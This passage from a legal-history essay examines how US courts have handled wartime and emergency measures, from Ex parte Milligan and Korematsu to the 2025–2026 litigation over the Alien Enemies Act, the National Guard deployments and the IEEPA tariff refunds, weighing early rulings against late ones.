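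The government held its two citizen prisoners, Yaser Hamdi and Jose Padilla, without trial instead of trying them before a commission. When Hamdi's case reached the Supreme Court in 2004, the justices disagreed about what *Milligan* meant for him. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for four justices, thought the ruling depended on Milligan being a civilian arrested at home. If the army had captured Milligan carrying a rifle on a Confederate battlefield, she wrote, the result might well have been different. Justice Clarence Thomas thought *Milligan* dealt with punishment and did not apply to holding a man to keep him out of the fighting.

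Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, read it most broadly. He thought the government had to bring criminal charges against a citizen accused of aiding the enemy unless Congress suspended habeas corpus, and he called *Quirin* "not this Court's finest hour." His evidence included the case of a First World War spy ring. The government tried the ring's American members in civilian courts, while a German member "was subjected to military process," according to a passage reproduced in vLex's *United States v. McDonald*.

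Scalia's history suggests that *Milligan* did protect Americans in situations like Milligan's. So does evidence from 1918 and 2001, which supports Cole on this point. For everyone else, the pessimists are closer to the truth. Congress set the ruling aside in 1867, the Court narrowed it in 1942, and the government's lawyers then used the narrowed version to justify new military commissions.

### Antiwar speech from Schenck to the present

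Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia, mailed leaflets to drafted men urging them to oppose conscription. In March 1919 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld his conviction under the Espionage Act. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that people may say many things in peacetime that no court would protect "so long as men fight," although the fighting had stopped four months earlier. A week later the Court upheld the ten-year sentence of Eugene Debs, the party's leader, for a speech in Canton, Ohio. Both rulings came after the fighting and still allowed the government to punish speech, so delay did not guarantee the calm that Justice David Davis had praised in Ex parte Milligan in 1866.

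The government charged far fewer people for opposing the Second World War than it had in the First, although the Espionage Act was still in force and *Schenck* and *Debs* were still good law. Biddle wrote in his memoir that he was anxious to avoid the kind of "hasty and harmful" state laws passed during the previous war. As Tushnet would predict, officials held back from prosecutions that people had come to regret, even though no court had forbidden them.

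Regret over the treatment of Debs did not restrain the government for long. In 1948 it indicted the leaders of the Communist Party, whom the public feared more than it had feared Debs. They were charged under the Smith Act, which made it a crime to advocate overthrowing the government by force, and the Supreme Court upheld their convictions in 1951.

According to Cole, *Yates v. United States* ended Smith Act prosecutions of Communists for what they advocated. The Court decided the case in 1957, two and a half years after the Senate censured Joseph McCarthy, the leading anti-Communist in Congress. Prosecutors then turned to the part of the act that punished membership in the party, until the Court's 1961 ruling on members' intent made those cases much harder to bring too.

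Prosecutors' switch to the membership clause is unusually good evidence that the rulings restrained them. If the public mood had already changed, they would probably have lost interest in Communists altogether, but they were still looking for ways to convict them.

During the Vietnam War the government still prosecuted people for encouraging resistance to the draft. In 1968 it convicted Benjamin Spock, the author of a famous book on child care, but an appeals court overturned the conviction the next year. The defendant in *Brandenburg*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 1969, was a leader of the Ku Klux Klan, but Tushnet says the justices understood what the decision would mean for antiwar protesters. Cole adds two more rulings from that war. In 1971 the Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war, and in 1972 it held that the attorney general could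 not wiretap domestic groups without a warrant.

Since then the government has not used the Espionage Act against people simply for criticizing a war, including the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. It has used the Act against people who disclosed secrets, including Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, who pleaded guilty under it in 2024. Speakers have also faced charges under the 1996 law against material support for terrorist groups. In 2011 a jury in Boston convicted Tarek Mehanna, a pharmacist, after hearing that he had translated al-Qaeda material, posted it online, and gone to Yemen to look for military training. The appeals court upheld the verdict based on the Yemen trip and did not decide whether the translations alone could be a crime.

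Tushnet had expected courts to uphold material-support convictions at first, then after several years to require proof that the defendant shared the supported group's illegal aims. The Supreme Court declined to require such proof in 2010, fourteen years after Congress passed the material-support law.

Foreigners have less protection here too. In 2025 immigration officers arrested several students over their support for the Palestinians, including Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had helped write an opinion article in the student newspaper. The government was trying to deport these students and did not charge them with a crime, so *Brandenburg* did not directly settle their cases. *Masquerading Behind a Facade of National Security* (Yamamoto and Oyama, 2019) notes a precedent that helps the government. In 1952 the Supreme Court cited *Korematsu* when it upheld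 the deportation of legal residents for their political associations.

Even so, this line of cases supports Cole better than the other two. An American can now give the speech that sent Debs to prison, at least partly because rulings blocked officials who still wanted to prosecute.

### Internment and its substitutes

No American court held the wartime camps unconstitutional while they were open, and *Korematsu* stood as precedent for more than seventy years. Court prohibitions alone therefore can't explain why no government has seriously proposed interning citizens again. This fits Tushnet's account, in which the restraint comes mainly from public regret.

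Congress acted on some of that regret. In 1950 it had authorized the attorney general, in an emergency, to detain people thought likely to spy or commit sabotage. No president used the power, but Japanese Americans campaigned against it because it reminded them of the camps. In 1971 Congress repealed it and passed the Non-Detention Act, which bans detaining citizens without congressional approval. Padilla later won his appeal in New York because of that ban.

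In June 2002 the Justice Department advised that the 1971 act did not prevent the president from holding citizens as enemy combatants. The New York judges disagreed, but the O'Connor opinion in *Hamdi* found that Congress had given the necessary permission in September 2001, when it authorized force against those responsible for the attacks. The act sets no standard for how specific such permission must be. The military held two citizens in the United States this way, whereas it had removed some 70,000 in 1942. Because the act proved so easy to satisfy, politics probably explains more of that difference than law does.

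In 2003 Cole thought that Jackson had worried too much about the "loaded weapon" of *Korematsu*, because eight of the nine justices then sitting had called the decision wrong and it had become an example of what not to do. Scalia was less confident when asked about the case in 2014: "you are kidding yourself if you think the same thing will not happen again" (quoted in Yamamoto and Oyama).

The next test came in January 2017, when President Trump barred people from seven mostly Muslim countries from entering the United States. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel had approved the order. Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, doubted that it was lawful and told her department not to defend it. Trump fired her. After courts blocked the order, the administration revised it twice. The third version followed a review of how well foreign governments shared information about travelers,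 and it also restricted entry by North Koreans and some Venezuelan officials.

In June 2018 the Supreme Court upheld the third version of Trump's travel ban, in *Trump v. Hawaii*, by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts asked only whether the ban could plausibly serve national security, leaving aside what Trump had said about Muslims. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, compared the decision to *Korematsu* because the government had again made vague claims about security and kept its review secret. Roberts called the comparison "wholly inapt," saying that an order keeping foreigners out was nothing like putting citizens in camps because of their race. He added that *Korematsu* was "gravely wrong the day it was decided."

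Yamamoto and Oyama argue that in *Trump v. Hawaii* the Court rejected one part of *Korematsu*, the mass imprisonment of a racial group, and repeated another, its extreme deference to the president. Roberts had a point, since courts have long left the admission of foreigners largely to the elected branches. But his distinction limits the lesson of *Korematsu* to something no government was likely to try again. The ruling for Trump was the more useful precedent for a president, and Jackson's warning about approving a measure during an emergency applies to it quite well. In June 2025 Trump relied on the same power to bar most travelers from twelve countries.

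### The Alien Enemies Act since 2025

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets the president detain and deport citizens of an enemy country during a declared war, or when a foreign government carries out or threatens an "invasion or predatory incursion." Presidents had used it three times, all in declared wars, according to MS NOW's *Supreme Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief*. As recently as 2001, the Justice Department described it as a power for "times of declared war."

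On March 14, 2025, Trump signed a proclamation invoking the Alien Enemies Act against Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, claiming that its crimes amounted to an incursion directed by Venezuela's government. Vladeck's *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?* notes that U.S. intelligence agencies rejected that claim, much as the FBI had rejected DeWitt's stories about signals to Japanese ships. The next day the government flew more than a hundred Venezuelans to a prison in El Salvador. Judge James Boasberg had ordered a halt, but planes already in the air did not turn back.

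*Ludecke v. Watkins* (1948) should have warned officials in March 2025 against moving so quickly under the Alien Enemies Act. In that case the Supreme Court let President Truman deport a German under the act three years after the fighting ended, and refused to second-guess his view that the war continued. But the justices also said that a court could decide what the act meant and whether the prisoner was in fact an enemy alien. In March 2025 the Justice Department drew up a form telling detainees that they had no right to a hearing, an appeal or judicial review.

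On April 7 the justices set Boasberg's orders aside by five votes to four, holding that the men had to file habeas corpus petitions in Texas, where the government was holding them. But the majority cited *Ludecke* and required the government to give each detainee enough notice to go to court before deporting him. All nine justices agreed that the detainees could get judicial review. When the government seemed about to deport another group from northern Texas, the Court stopped it shortly before one in the morning on April 19. In May it held that a day's notice was not enough.

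In September a panel of the appeals court in New Orleans ruled two to one against the proclamation itself, finding "no invasion or predatory incursion," as TRT World's *US court blocks Trump's use of 1798 wartime law* reports. The full court withdrew that ruling and heard the case again. On August 13, 2026, it dismissed the case as moot because the government had already deported the three plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law. Judge Jennifer Walker Elrod wrote that the Supreme Court had expressly allowed the government to do this, according to El Diario NY's *¿Qué significa que Corte deseche demanda contra Ley de Enemigos Extranjeros* (2026). Other suits over the act are still pending.

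Vladeck thinks the government made the case moot to avoid defending the proclamation, and he calls the litigation as a whole a bad defeat for Trump. As far as anyone outside the government knows, it has deported nobody under the act since the flights of March 15, 2025, though it has continued to deport Venezuelans by other means.

This episode gives Cole's view the least support, since no earlier ruling kept the government from using the act. It also fits Tushnet's worry that regret over internment would protect citizens but not foreigners. *Ludecke* became useful only when judges applied it within weeks, while most of the detainees were still in Texas. The Supreme Court's order still protects those in the northern part of the state. But the government ended the main case before a final ruling, so the next president who wants to use the act will face no binding appeals decision on whether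 a gang's crimes can count as an invasion.

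## Whether courts can rule while the emergency lasts

The Supreme Court stopped the deportations from northern Texas five weeks after the first flights to El Salvador, while the government still maintained that a gang was invading the country. That speed suggests that judges chose to wait in some of the cases that took much longer. In *Coronavirus, Civil Liberties, and the Courts*, an essay from the spring of 2020, the law professors Lindsay Wiley and Stephen Vladeck argue that judges should review emergency measures as they happen, with the same tests they use at any other time.

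In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Texas ordered doctors to postpone surgery that was not urgent, and its attorney general said this covered abortions. A trial judge blocked that use of the order, but on April 7 an appeals court overruled him. It relied on *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 decision that let a state fine people who refused smallpox vaccination. The appeals court read *Jacobson* as allowing a state to restrict any constitutional right during an epidemic, as long as the restriction has some real connection to the danger and does not plainly violate the Constitution. Texas relaxed its order about two weeks later, and the next January the Supreme Court vacated the appeals court's judgment as moot.

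Wiley and Vladeck call this approach "suspension." They object that it makes sense only for a short crisis, and nobody in 2020 knew how long the epidemic would last. They also think it is unnecessary, because the ordinary tests already take into account how strong the government's reasons are, and those reasons are strong in an epidemic. An appeals court in Atlanta applied the usual abortion test to a similar order in Alabama and left in place an injunction that let doctors decide which procedures could wait. According to a Jotwell review of their essay, courts that kept to ordinary review in those first months mostly upheld the restrictions or narrowed them, for example by allowing drive-in church services where a state allowed similar secular gatherings.

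Even if ordinary review usually gives the same answer, the choice of approach mattered in Texas, where the government's reasons were weak and the appeals court hardly examined them. Wiley and Vladeck's main argument concerns cases like that one. They argue that officials are most likely to overreach in a crisis, and that independent judges may be the only people who can stop them.

The law professor Ilya Somin, who wrote the review, also answers the complaint that judges know nothing about epidemics. He argues that most governors don't either and rely on expert advice, and that a court can hear the same experts. He also thinks officials will prepare better evidence if they expect to defend it. These arguments work better for an epidemic than for a war, since the data on infections are mostly public.

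### One standard for every emergency

Tyler extends the argument to wars. She prefers an approach she calls "business as usual," partly because people may disagree about whether there is an emergency at all. Even federal judges disagreed about whether Covid-19 justified releasing prisoners early. Courts in one region granted 47.5 percent of such requests, while courts in another granted only 13.7 percent. If emergencies had special rules, someone would have to decide when they apply, and the president, who gains power from them, is a poor choice.

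Emergencies also do not end on a clear date. Tyler cites the historian Mary Dudziak, who found that the periods for which the United States awarded campaign medals covered almost all of the twentieth century. A Senate committee discovered in 1973 that Franklin Roosevelt's 1933 proclamation closing the banks for four days was still in force. Tyler thinks international human rights law handles this better. Under that law, a government that wants to limit certain rights must formally declare an emergency and lift the limits when it ends, and it can never suspend others, such as the right not to be tortured.

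Tyler's best evidence concerns what presidents expect of courts. Attorney General Francis Biddle and other advisers repeatedly told Roosevelt that he could not detain citizens without a suspension of habeas corpus. Biddle recalled that this did not trouble Roosevelt, because "the Constitution has never greatly bothered any wartime President." Roosevelt thought the Supreme Court would have to settle the legal question, but in *Korematsu* the justices deferred to the military judgment he had approved. Roosevelt and the Court each left the constitutional question to the other, and 70,000 citizens were detained without either seriously examining it.

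This is a good reply to Jackson and Tushnet, who want judges to stand aside so that officials will feel responsible for what they do, because Roosevelt did not feel responsible. It is a weaker reply to the worry that judges who rule will approve the measure, as they did in *Korematsu*. Justice Black, who wrote that opinion, said decades later that he would write it the same way again. Tyler's standard depends on judges applying it when they are frightened, and she concedes that few Supreme Court decisions have followed it in wartime.

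### The steel mills, 1952

The clearest of those few cases came during the Korean War. Steelworkers had not had a raise since 1950, and a federal wage board proposed one of 26 cents an hour. The companies refused to pay it unless they could charge $12 a ton more than price controls allowed. President Truman's advisers told him that a strike would endanger the supply of ammunition and the nuclear program.

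At 10:30 p.m. on April 8, 1952, less than two hours before a strike was due to start, Truman announced that he was taking over most of the country's steel mills. His commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, asked the companies' presidents to stay on and run the mills for the government. At first little changed, except that the government kept a separate set of books and expected the mills to fly the flag, according to Korman's primer on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Twenty-seven minutes after Truman finished speaking, lawyers for two companies went to a judge's house with a written motion.

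On April 9 Judge Alexander Holtzoff refused the steel companies a temporary restraining order, saying he was very reluctant to nullify a president's act and saw no immediate harm. The companies then asked for a full trial as soon as possible. The Justice Department said it needed time to prepare, so the new judge, David Pine, suggested that the companies seek preliminary injunctions instead.

Pine heard them on April 24 and 25. Holmes Baldridge, arguing for the government, said the only limits on a president's power in an emergency were elections and impeachment. When Pine said this sounded like an argument from expediency, Baldridge called it "expediency backed by power," which appalled the White House. Pine ruled against the seizure on April 29. He wrote that a strike would do the public less harm than a timid ruling that gave some support to unlimited presidential power.

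Pine signed the injunction on April 30, but the government kept the mills because the court of appeals stayed his order the same day, by five votes to four. On May 3 the Supreme Court agreed to take the case without waiting for the court of appeals to decide it. It kept the stay but barred the government from raising wages in the meantime. Union and company negotiators at the White House had just reached a tentative deal. Once the companies heard that the government could no longer impose a raise, they stopped making concessions.

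The justices heard argument on May 12 and 13, voted on May 16 and ruled on June 2, by six votes to three, that Truman's seizure of the steel mills was unlawful. Justice Hugo Black wrote in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that a president's power must come from Congress or from the Constitution. Congress had passed two laws allowing seizures under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions and called one law's procedure too slow. In 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to let presidents seize companies to stop strikes. Black also rejected the argument that Truman could take control of factories at home as commander in chief.

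The government had urged the Court to leave the constitutional question for later, because the companies could sue for money if the seizure turned out to be illegal. Black doubted that they could, and thought the damage would be very hard to measure. The Court therefore finally decided the constitutional question, though the case had only reached a preliminary injunction.

Truman was furious but obeyed. He told Congress in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (1952) that he had "immediately ordered" the government to give up the mills. It had held them for 55 days, including 33 after Pine signed his injunction.

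The workers struck the day of the ruling and stayed out for more than seven weeks. Korman puts the losses at 21 million tons of steel, $400 million in wages and a third of the country's arms production. General James Van Fleet reported the next year that his troops in Korea had been short of ammunition that summer and early fall. Posner and Vermeule fear this sort of harm from judges who intervene too early. But the Court had blocked only one way of keeping the mills running. Truman could have asked a court to halt the strike for 80 days under the Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 labor law. He thought that unfair to the workers and asked Congress for a seizure law instead. The Senate voted it down, 47 to 32, and asked him to use Taft-Hartley, but he still refused.

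### Why it took only 55 days

The steel companies did not dispute the danger. Chief Justice Fred Vinson complained in dissent that nobody had contradicted the government's statements about the need for steel. The majority could accept those statements and still rule against Truman, because the issue was whether he or Congress had the power to act. It was harder to avoid judging the threat for the justices in *Korematsu* and for Judge Greenberg, who had to decide whether open deportation hearings would help terrorists.

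The legal question was also unusually simple because Truman claimed no statutory authority. When Roosevelt seized Montgomery Ward in 1944, by contrast, his lawyers argued that a wartime labor law covered the company, and the army still held the stores ten months later.

The steel mill owners could go to court as soon as Truman finished speaking. They were rich and free, and 21 lawyers appeared for them before Pine. Mitsuye Endo sued from a camp, and the Venezuelans whom the government flew to El Salvador had almost no chance to sue at all. Tyler repeats a student's question about why the Court was protecting property when it finally stood up to a president in wartime. It may have mattered that the case was about property, but the owners' resources mattered too.

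The government wanted a quick answer too. On the same day, both sides asked the Supreme Court to take the case, and Truman expected to win. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices, and Vinson had privately advised the president that the Court would probably uphold the seizure. Truman was also unpopular and leading an undeclared war, and most major newspapers had condemned him. A president in a stronger position might have delayed, or hesitated longer before complying.

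Most presidents obey the Supreme Court, so Truman's compliance is the most common of these conditions. The question of whether Congress permitted a measure also comes up fairly often. It is much less common for the victims of an emergency measure to be as free and wealthy as the steel companies, or for the government's account of the danger not to affect the result.

### Taney's ruling in 1861

Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled even faster in *Ex parte Merryman*, but nobody obeyed him. In April 1861, after a mob in Baltimore attacked soldiers going to defend Washington, Lincoln authorized the army to suspend habeas corpus along the rail route from Philadelphia. On May 25 soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland farmer and militia officer accused of helping to destroy railroad bridges, and locked him in Fort McHenry. His lawyers went to Taney, who ordered General George Cadwalader to bring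 Merryman to court on May 27.

In May 1861, Chief Justice Taney ordered General Cadwalader to bring John Merryman, a prisoner at Fort McHenry, to court. Cadwalader instead sent an officer with a letter saying that the president had authorized him to suspend habeas corpus. Taney ordered a marshal to seize the general for contempt, but the marshal reported the next day that he could not get past the fort's gate. Three days after Merryman's arrest, Taney announced that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. He had his written opinion sent to Lincoln, who kept the suspension in place. Merryman left the fort in July, after a civilian grand jury had indicted him for treason, but the government never tried him.

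Lincoln's defenders point out that Taney did not order Merryman's release and left the president to decide what to do. But Cadwalader had disobeyed Taney's order to produce Merryman. Tyler adds that Taney was acting alone as a circuit judge, so nobody knows what the whole Court would have done, or whether Lincoln would have ignored it too.

The conditions in Ex parte Merryman (1861) were almost the reverse of those in the 1952 steel seizure case. The president thought the capital might fall, Congress was not in session, and the prisoner was held in a fort. Taney's view that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus fared better later. In 1863 Congress passed its own suspension act, the law that justified Milligan's release. But Congress had several reasons to legislate, and Taney's opinion may not have been an important one.

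### Churches during the pandemic

In May 2020 California limited worship services to a quarter of a building's capacity, with a maximum of 100 people. A church asked the Supreme Court for an emergency injunction, and on May 29, in *South Bay United Pentecostal Church v. Newsom*, the justices refused by five votes to four. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that there was no vaccine or effective treatment, and that the state put similar or stricter limits on lectures and concerts. He thought elected officials should have wide latitude while the facts were changing. Justice Brett Kavanaugh dissented, pointing out that supermarkets and hair salons faced no such cap.

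In July the Court turned down a church in Nevada, again by one vote, though the state let casinos fill half their space and limited churches to 50 people. In his dissent, Justice Samuel Alito accepted that courts should tolerate blunt rules at the start of an emergency, when officials have little time or information. But he thought that after four months courts should expect rules that take more account of people's rights.

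In October 2020 New York imposed limits of 10 or 25 worshippers in areas with many infections. On November 25, about seven weeks later, the Supreme Court blocked them by five votes to four in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. The governor had already relaxed the limits on the churches and synagogues that sued, and Chief Justice Roberts thought this made an order unnecessary. The majority answered that the governor could bring the limits back at any time, reasoning that judges did not apply in Montgomery Ward's case.

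New York's limits were tighter than California's, and officials had learned more about the disease since May, so the Court could have reached different results without changing its mind. But Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had also died in September, and her successor, Amy Coney Barrett, gave the summer's four dissenters a fifth vote. Tyler treats the change in membership as a major cause of the shift. In April 2021 the Court blocked a California rule that limited religious gatherings in private homes to three households.

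These rulings show that judges can decide for people who sue during an emergency, and that officials will comply. They are poor evidence of whether the decisions were safe. Justice Sonia Sotomayor accused the majority of playing "a deadly game" with the advice of health officials. The trial judge in New York had found that the church that sued had no outbreaks after it reopened. The winter wave of infections then spread through states with and without limits on worship, and it is nearly impossible to say whether the Court's order caused any of the deaths.

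The Court intervened much less when other people sued. Tyler finds that it deferred to the government on prison conditions and abortion in the same months. A prisoner who sued during the pandemic would not have gotten help from the courts much faster than Endo did. Tyler concludes that many justices cared more about the particular rights at stake than about any consistent view of emergencies. Mariner (2021) warns in *Shifting Standards of Judicial Review During the Coronavirus Pandemic* that some judges were changing the standards of review in ways that could permanently strengthen rights to religious exercise and weaken abortion rights. Somin saw a similar change outside the courts, where liberals who had opposed deference after September 11 now favored it and conservatives had moved the other way.

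The justices also tried waiting during the pandemic. In June 2021 landlords asked them to lift a national ban on evicting tenants, which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had imposed to slow infections. Kavanaugh thought the ban was unlawful but voted to leave it in place because it was due to expire in a few weeks. The agency replaced it with a similar ban in August, and the Court blocked the new ban on August 26. *Judicial Review of Emergency Administration* (2022) recounts that the Court also blocked a federal rule on vaccination and masks in workplaces in January 2022, about ten weeks after the government issued it.

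### Troops in American cities, 2025

In June 2025 people in Los Angeles protested against immigration raids, and some protesters were violent. On June 7 President Trump took control of part of California's National Guard, the state's reserve force, over Governor Gavin Newsom's objections. A federal law allows this during an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president cannot enforce the law "with the regular forces." On June 12 Judge Charles Breyer ruled that none of these conditions existed and ordered Trump to return the troops to Newsom. An appeals court suspended the order within hours. A week later it sided with Trump, holding that judges must defer heavily to his view of the facts, according to the Cato Institute. Some of the troops stayed under federal control until the end of December.

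In Portland, Oregon, the government lost sooner. Trump announced on September 27 that he was sending troops there, and on October 4 Judge Karin Immergut, whom he had appointed, blocked the use of Oregon's Guard. She found that his description of the city was "simply untethered to the facts." The government responded overnight by sending Guard members from California. After a telephone hearing the next evening, Immergut barred the government from deploying any state's Guard in Oregon. She then held a three-day trial, with testimony from police and federal officers, and on November 7 gave final judgment against the deployment, 41 days after Trump announced it.

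Immergut's trial suggests that judges do not need undisputed facts to rule quickly. The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the protests were, so she heard witnesses and decided. It helped that the protests were outdoors and that local police had watched them every night. She also did not face the problem of secret evidence that worried Justice Jackson.

Judge April Perry blocked the deployment in Illinois on October 9. The appeals court let Trump keep control of the troops but not deploy them, so Guard members from Texas spent weeks at a base outside Chicago with little to do. On December 23 the Supreme Court voted six to three against letting the deployment go ahead. It read "regular forces" to mean the regular military, which the president can rarely use to enforce the law at home. This was only an interim order, but on December 31 Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from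 Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland. He said the troops might return. In Washington, where the president has more authority over the Guard, a judge had ruled against a similar deployment in November, but an appeals court let it continue.

### What an early win is worth

Most early rulings against the government are narrow or provisional, and higher courts often stay them. Still, a ruling that only requires a president to get permission can be a serious limit if permission is hard to get. *Youngstown* left Congress free to authorize the seizure that the Court had condemned, but Congress refused, so the narrow ruling settled the matter.

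An early ruling may help the plaintiff no more than a late one if a higher court suspends it. In Los Angeles and Chicago, trial judges issued preliminary rulings within days of the troop deployments. Troops patrolled Los Angeles because an appeals court suspended the ruling there. Another appeals court left most of the Chicago ruling in force, which kept troops off that city's streets. In 2025, importers had to keep paying emergency tariffs that a trade court had ruled unlawful, because a higher court had suspended the ruling.

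Officials have rarely defied a court as openly as they did in Merryman. They are more likely to look for a way around an order, as they did in Portland, and judges can often respond if they are still overseeing the case, as Judge Immergut did there within a day. In March 2025, Judge Boasberg could not respond in time because the Venezuelans were already in the air, so speed matters most when the government can move people beyond a court's reach.

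These rulings are provisional, which can even be an advantage because they can be easier to abandon. Chief Justice Rehnquist argued for waiting partly because *Quirin*, a hurried decision for the government, lasted as precedent. The *South Bay* order of May 2020 was also a hurried decision for the government, and lower courts relied on it for months. But it only refused one church temporary relief, and the justices abandoned its approach within the same pandemic, whereas they took more than seventy years to disown *Korematsu*.

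## What a late ruling can put right

Judges who let a measure continue during a lawsuit are partly guessing at what they could repair afterward. The guess is safest with money, since the government can return what it took unlawfully. It is harder to make up for years in prison, or for losing control of a company or institution that someone else has run in the meantime.

### Tariffs and refunds

In February 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drugs and migration and put tariffs on goods from China, Canada and Mexico. In April he declared another over the trade deficit and extended the tariffs to most of the world. He relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports in an emergency but does not mention tariffs. A New York wine importer and four other small businesses sued in the Court of International Trade, which handles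 customs disputes. On May 28, 2025, the court ruled the tariffs unlawful and ordered the government to stop collecting them.

That ruling came quickly, less than four months after the first tariff took effect. But an appeals court suspended the order the next day, and on June 10 extended the suspension until the appeal was over. The Justice Department had told the judges that importers who won would get their money back with interest, which made waiting seem to do little harm. In August the appeals court agreed, seven to four, that the tariffs were unlawful, but the government kept collecting them until the Supreme Court ruled against them, six to three, in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026, almost nine months after the first ruling.

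The justices gave no instructions about refunds, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh predicted in dissent that the refund process would be a "mess." The government had collected about $166 billion in tariffs from more than 330,000 importers. Learning Resources, the Illinois toymaker the ruling is named after, did not win its own case because it had sued in an ordinary trial court in Washington, which was the wrong court for such a suit. In April, *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), a one-paragraph order from the federal appeals court in Washington, sent the suit back for dismissal.

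Importers deposit estimated duties when goods arrive, and customs officials set the final amount later, a step called liquidation. According to the National Law Review, Customs and Border Protection, which collects the duties, maintains that it can reopen a final bill on its own for only 90 days. In April 2026 the agency opened an online portal for refunds, but it generally did not accept shipments whose bills had been final for more than 80 days unless the importer had its own court order.

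For most of the money this worked. The agency had accepted $130.94 billion in refunds by November 24, according to The Straits Times' *US companies sue for US$31 billion in tariff refunds*. That is close to four-fifths of what it took, about nine months after the ruling. (A higher figure of nearly $138 billion, from late October, counts refunds that the agency's system had validated, which is not the same as paying them.)

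Many of the importers still waiting did not sue. Judge Richard Eaton, who handles all the refund cases, ordered the agency on April 17 to recalculate every importer's bill. The government appealed, relying on *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 decision that generally stops federal courts from issuing orders to protect people outside the lawsuit. The government says it will pay importers who get their own orders. About 7,000 have sued, according to Money Talks News. For many of the rest, a lawyer would cost more than the refund.

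On October 8 Eaton tried another route and certified a class action for importers that had not sued. Their lawyers asked him on November 10 to order refunds for the whole class (Rogelberg 2026, *American importers are one step closer to receiving $166 billion*), and the government has until December 9 to respond. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *IEEPA Refund Litigation Continues As Importers Consider Individual CIT Filings* (2026) that refunds through the class could take years. Importers have two years to sue, and the first deadlines would fall in February 2027, but the class action pauses the deadline for its members, according to Moroses (2026), in *Trade Court Says Tariff Refund Class Pauses Claims Deadline*.

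Some people who bore the cost have no claim on the government. Refunds go to the importer of record, the business or person legally responsible for the duty. When someone orders a taxed item from abroad, the importer of record may be the delivery company. Shoppers paid through higher prices. James (2026), in *Trump’s Tariffs face $31 billion refund lawsuit. Will Americans benefit?*, cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that about 26 percent of the 2025 tariff increase reached consumer prices. Customers have sued Costco, Amazon and other retailers for a share of the refunds. Costco has promised to pass its refunds on through lower prices, but it is asking a court to dismiss one of these suits, arguing that the customer got what he paid for at the posted price.

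The refunds are also too late for any business that closed in 2025 because it could not pay the duties. Interest compensates for the delay in getting the money back, but does not replace customers who went elsewhere.

The government then repeated the sequence. On the day of the Supreme Court's ruling, Trump announced a 10 percent tariff under a different law, which allows an import duty for 150 days. The Rio Times' *Importers Sue for US$31 Billion in Refunds* (2026) reports that the trade court ruled against this tariff on May 7 but ordered refunds for only three plaintiffs, a spice importer, a toy company and the state of Washington. An appeals court paused those refunds in June, and the tariff expired in July. The government still holds more than $31 billion from it, and on December 2 two companies filed a class action to recover the money for everyone who paid.

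### Five dollars for Milligan

In 1868 Milligan also sued over the time he had already lost, naming General Hovey, members of the commission and others involved in his arrest as defendants. Thomas Hendricks, a future vice president, represented him, and Benjamin Harrison, a future president, defended the officers.

The 1863 act that helped free Milligan also limited such suits. It gave officers a defense if they had followed the president's orders, and it barred claims more than two years old. Judge Thomas Drummond told the jury that the commission had acted without authority. But because Milligan had waited until March 1868 to sue, the jurors could count only what he had suffered from March 1866 until his release that April, about four weeks of his eighteen months in confinement. On May 30, 1871, the jury found for him and awarded five dollars. Some accounts say that a statute fixed the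 sum. If it did not, the jurors may have had no wish to reward him, since five dollars was little even for four weeks.

Someone in Milligan's position today might not get even that. The federal government cannot be sued for money unless Congress has agreed, so people who have been wrongly detained often sue officials personally. In 1982 the Supreme Court gave presidents complete immunity from damages for their official acts. It also protected most other officials, under what is called qualified immunity, unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established when they acted.

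Jose Padilla sued John Yoo, a Justice Department lawyer whose memos had supported the detention of enemy combatants and harsh interrogation. Padilla asked for one dollar and a declaration that the government had violated his rights. In 2012 an appeals court in San Francisco dismissed the case. It held that while Yoo was at the department, from 2001 to 2003, no decision had clearly given a citizen held as an enemy combatant the same protections as an ordinary prisoner, and it was not clear that the treatment Padilla described was torture.

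Under this rule, a late judgment can also help the next victim, because an official who repeats a condemned measure can no longer plead that the law was unclear. Cole could cite this in support of his view. But it helps only if a court reaches the merits, and since 2009 judges have been free to grant immunity without saying whether the official did anything wrong. In 2017 the Supreme Court also blocked most of a damages suit by foreigners whom the government had jailed in harsh conditions after September 11, reasoning that Congress should decide whether to allow such suits.

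### Payments for the internment

Congress first offered Japanese Americans compensation in 1948, with a law that let them claim for lost property. The law required proof, which families who had left most of their papers behind struggled to provide. It did not cover lost wages or the imprisonment itself. The government paid about $37 million on claims of about $148 million. In 1983, Congress's commission on the internment estimated the lost income and property at between $810 million and $2 billion in 1983 dollars.

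Former internees sought compensation in court and failed. William Hohri, a former internee, led a class action in March 1983 that sought about $27 billion. It used the same newly found records that reopened Korematsu's case, but claims for money against the government must be filed within six years. Judge Louis Oberdorfer ruled in 1984 that the deadline had passed long before. An appeals court revived the property claims because the government had concealed evidence, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1987 that the case had gone to the wrong appeals court. The correct one upheld Oberdorfer's ruling in 1988.

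In August 1988, President Ronald Reagan signed the Civil Liberties Act, which apologized and promised $20,000 to each internee who was alive on the day he signed it. The first checks went to the oldest survivors in October 1990. The government eventually paid about $1.6 billion to about 82,000 people. Around 120,000 had passed through the camps, so close to 40,000 died too early to qualify, and their children received nothing for them. The $20,000 was worth a little under $2,800 in 1945 dollars, as compensation for confinement that could last three years.

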